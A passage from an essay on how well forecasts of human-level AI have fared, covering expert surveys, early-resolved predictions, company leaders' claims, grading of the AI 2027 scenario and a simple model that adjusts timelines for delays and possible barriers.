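independent opinions. With a correlation of 0.5, the 18 futurists count as about two people.

AI researchers have not always promised that human-level AI would arrive soon. After about 1973, few experts discussed it as a medium-term possibility, partly because the early failures had embarrassed the field. The collection contains only three forecasts made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three extrapolated computing power.

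The 1972 survey of computer scientists is a better guide to what ordinary researchers thought. In it, 27 per cent expected human-level machines within 20 years, and another 32 per cent expected them in 20 to 50. Both predictions had failed by 2022, so most respondents were too optimistic. But more than two in five were not, and some of them may prove to have been too pessimistic. The survey did not measure how confident respondents were, and Muehlhauser knows of no similar survey until 2005.

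### Why experts judge these dates badly

The psychologist James Shanteau compared professions and found that the nature of the task largely determines how well experts judge. They do well when the task repeats, when they can break it into parts and, above all, when they soon learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain knows the result the next day. After a year, the forecaster can check whether it rained on about 70 per cent of those days.

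A researcher who makes 20-year predictions about human-level AI will learn the outcome of only one or two in a career. The task is also unique, and experts disagree about what would count as success. Armstrong and his co-authors find that AI prediction clearly meets only one of the favourable conditions on Shanteau's list, which is that people expect some errors.

They recommend breaking the problem into parts, and note that experts often do better if they design a simple model and use its prediction. Biological Anchors was such a model, and when its date began to look too late, others could find the growth rate responsible. Forecasters can also get feedback by predicting results a year or two ahead. Many have done so since 2024, and their record looks very different from the earlier one.

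### Forecasts that came true early

In four surveys, AI Impacts asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest round, the answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. The expected wait fell by 27 years, from 45 to 18. Eight of those years had passed between the first and last surveys, and the other 19 came from researchers giving earlier dates.

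A sceptic could say that 18 years falls within the range forecasters have always favoured. The answers also depend heavily on wording. When the same survey asked when machines could take over every occupation, the even-chance date was 2098, or 56 years later, and the researchers who ran it don't know why the gap is so large. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives 2116 as the 2023 answer to this question and 2164 as the 2022 answer. Researchers' dates also haven't moved steadily earlier across different surveys. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median between 2040 and 2050 from experts polled several years earlier.

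Ten per cent of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied, and the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings lead people to underrate its methods. But better sampling would not give the respondents more feedback.

The median respondent to the 2024 survey expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, 28 years earlier. In November the Lean community certified the proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a less pessimistic forecast from a panel known as LEAP, whose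 median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or help substantially, by 2040.

The same panel underestimated the pace of progress in software. The research organisation METR measures the length of task a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, based on how long the task takes a human expert. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the best figure was 1.5 hours when a round of questions opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model, so more than four-fifths of the expected rise had occurred in under three weeks.

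Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public were among those who predicted the slowest AI progress. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace. Todd joined the panel in August 2025, and the table includes two of his forecasts, which were higher than most.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
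| --- | --- | --- |
| Best score on the FrontierMath problems, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

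Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and because he couldn't tell whether this would last, he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also didn't appreciate that a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a test can take as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20. Shannon had warned of a similar mistake in 1963, in a passage that Muehlhauser reprints. He said that people extrapolate in straight lines while technology tends to grow exponentially, so "our prophecies, more often than not, are far too conservative".

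This record is strong evidence against a general rule that AI forecasts are too optimistic. It is weaker evidence that forecasts will keep being too pessimistic, because one change of pace in 2024 probably caused many of the misses. The questions were also mostly about tests and sales, while most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now.

Some groups also did well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a survey whose typical respondent worked in AI and expected human-level AI by 2040. Their median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. They slightly overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, expecting a top score of 88 per cent by the end of 2025 when the best model reached 81. But they underestimated the revenue of the leading companies, forecasting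 only about half the actual figure. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* adds that OpenAI's o3 passed the median forecast for FrontierMath a year early.

### Company leaders

The heads of AI companies were the main group to predict progress too early. Todd concludes that anyone who read their "in six months" as "in six to 18 months" would have done quite well. These leaders see models before release, so they have better information than outsiders, but they also use their forecasts to raise money. Builders also guessed too early and most onlookers too late in the chess forecasts of 1989 and in the experiments on the planning fallacy.

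AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports a much worse record for public predictions. By September 2026, it had counted four of the five it had settled as misses, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site picks the most attention-getting predictions, and because it grades them only as "hit" or "missed", a forecast that came true three months late gets the same grade as one that never will.

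Anthropic's best-known forecast is still unresolved. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", roughly a system that outperforms Nobel prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, tries to define it precisely enough to test, and judges it unlikely to come true. If Todd's rule also applied to two-year forecasts, powerful AI would arrive between early 2027 and early 2031.

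### AI 2027

The most closely graded recent forecast is AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming at the leading company early in 2027 and then speeds up AI research. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, arrives by the end of that year.

The year 2027 was closer to the authors' most likely single year for this, though many readers took it as the date by which the authors thought it would probably have happened. A year with a 20 per cent chance is the most likely one if the remaining probability is spread thinly over the following decades, even though the event will probably happen later. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, as telling readers in December 2025 that "our timelines were longer than 2027 when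 we published".

*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the numbers in the AI 2027 scenario with what happened. It estimates a pace of progress for each number, where 1 means as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the scenario had the leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, six months after publication, or at about a third of the pace. OpenAI's revenue of about $20 billion a year was slightly ahead of the scenario's $18 billion.

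Overall they put the pace at about 65 per cent in February 2026, and in July they raised it to about 75. To correct a forecast by its pace, divide:

actual time = forecast time / pace

Twenty-four months of the scenario therefore take about 37 months at 65 per cent of its pace and 32 months at 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, the step from automated programming to superintelligence moves from 2027 to a period between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought even this was a little early, because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly later on.

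The average depends on which measures it includes. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65 per cent came mostly from test scores and data centres. On the measure closest to the scenario's argument, how much AI speeds up the companies' own research, the authors' estimate was only 17 per cent of the forecast. One of them replied that revenue had since passed the scenario's forecast. Revenue is good evidence of how useful the models are, but only indirect evidence of the speed of research. By August the authors were giving a range of 70 to 90 per cent, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them.

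Their own forecast dates moved much more than the pace did. The table shows the dates by which Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland gave a 50% chance of an "automated coder", an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | After 2027 | 2030, for a slightly stronger system |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
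| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, explain the change in April. The task length in METR's tests was doubling faster than they had assumed, about every four months by Kokotajlo's new estimate instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut the task length he thought an automated coder would need from three years of human work to one. That cut alone, which rests on his judgement of a single model, brings the date forward by about six months at one doubling every four months (4 × log₂ 3).

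Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a second method. They estimated how many times faster programmers work with AI, called the uplift, and assumed that the gain above 1 doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19:

5 × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months

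which gives May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a figure the authors derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the wait is only about 15 months. Kokotajlo found it reassuring that this method, the one based on task length and a third based on revenue gave him similar dates. The authors admit, though, that they may have leaned towards their existing views when choosing the inputs.

The latest update moved the dates again. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher", a system that a company would prefer to the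 world's best human research team, in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all office work before 2028.

Less than a year earlier, newspapers had reported that the group was postponing its predictions. New measurements can justify frequent revisions, but these revisions have been large. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4 per cent chance to an acceleration of 1.7 by November, and the authors could not confidently explain why it had been wrong. The new dates also depend heavily on METR's estimate for one company. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and the case for 2027 is much weaker if it is near 1.3.

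### Correcting for delay and for a barrier

The pace of AI 2027 comes from its own results. Discounting a forecast that has no results yet requires using a ratio from older forecasts, and those ratios vary enormously.

| Forecast | Years expected | Years taken | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simon on chess, 1957 | 10 | 40 | 4 |
| Brin on self-driving cars, 2012 | 5 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Average guess on chess at the 1989 computer championship | 16 | 8 | 0.5 |
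| AI researchers on a major open problem in mathematics, 2024 | 30 | 2 | 0.07 |

The largest ratio is about 60 times the smallest, so an average of them would be useless. A forecaster can do better by comparing a new promise only with similar earlier ones. For a company head's promise about next year's model, the forecaster might use other such promises, which suggest a ratio between 1 and 3. For a promise of driverless cars in every city, the forecaster would use carmakers' earlier promises, which were much less accurate.

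A list like this can only include forecasts that eventually came true, so its ratios measure delays but leave out the barriers that kept other forecasts from coming true. Lenat's forecast that Cyc would learn by itself, for example, has no ratio because Cyc never did.

Measuring progress against a forecast before its deadline has the same weakness. In the earlier example, two approaches start at 40 points and gain 6 a year at first, but one has a ceiling of 110 and the other a ceiling of 80. On a straight-line forecast, both reach 100 in ten years. After five years the forecast gain is 30 points, but the first approach has gained 24 and the second 21, which is 80 and 70 per cent of the forecast pace. Dividing ten years by these percentages gives revised forecasts of 12.5 and about 14 years. The first approach actually takes 23 years because it keeps slowing down, and the second never reaches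 100 because its ceiling is 80.

The chance of a barrier therefore needs a separate number. Let b be the probability that the approach faces one, and let F(T) be the probability that it reaches the target by year T if it doesn't. Then

P(target by T) = (1 − b) × F(T)

The median date is the year T when (1 − b)F(T) reaches one half, or F(T) = 0.5 / (1 − b). A larger b moves the median later, even if nothing else changes.

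The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel this way in spring 2026, using a definition of human-level AI that left out physical work. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that such AI would exist before 2100 and, if it did, an even chance that it would arrive by 2050 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Including the 20 per cent chance that it would not exist before 2100, the overall chance reaches one half in about 2057, when F(T) is 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5 per cent, although reporters could easily quote 2050 as the experts' date. This calculation is only approximate because it combines median answers, and the 20 per cent includes arrival after 2100. If the chance of no such AI before 2100 were a third, the median would be 2065.

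At b = 0.5, F(T) would have to reach 100 per cent. If b is higher, the approach has no median arrival date, because it is more likely than not that it will never arrive. Someone who gives a 60 per cent chance that language models face a barrier can't sensibly say in what year they expect the models to reach human level. But if they think an approach without a barrier would have an even chance of arriving by 2035, they can still give language models a 20 per cent chance by then.

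Brendan Halstead, who co-wrote the updates to AI 2027, made a similar correction in August. His results from the model were a 70 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 per cent by January 2035. He thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60 and 80. This cut both by about an eighth, roughly the same effect as adding a one-in-eight chance of a barrier. Assuming only a slower pace would have reduced the 2030 figure by a larger proportion than the 2035 figure.

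The probability b applies to one approach, and another approach may reach the target. Suppose that language models have a 60 per cent chance of facing a barrier, and a 90 per cent chance of reaching human level by 2060 if they don't face one. If they do face one, suppose that researchers have a 30 per cent chance of reaching human level by 2060 with another approach. The probability of human-level AI by 2060 is then 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54, so its median date is before 2060, although language models alone have no median date.
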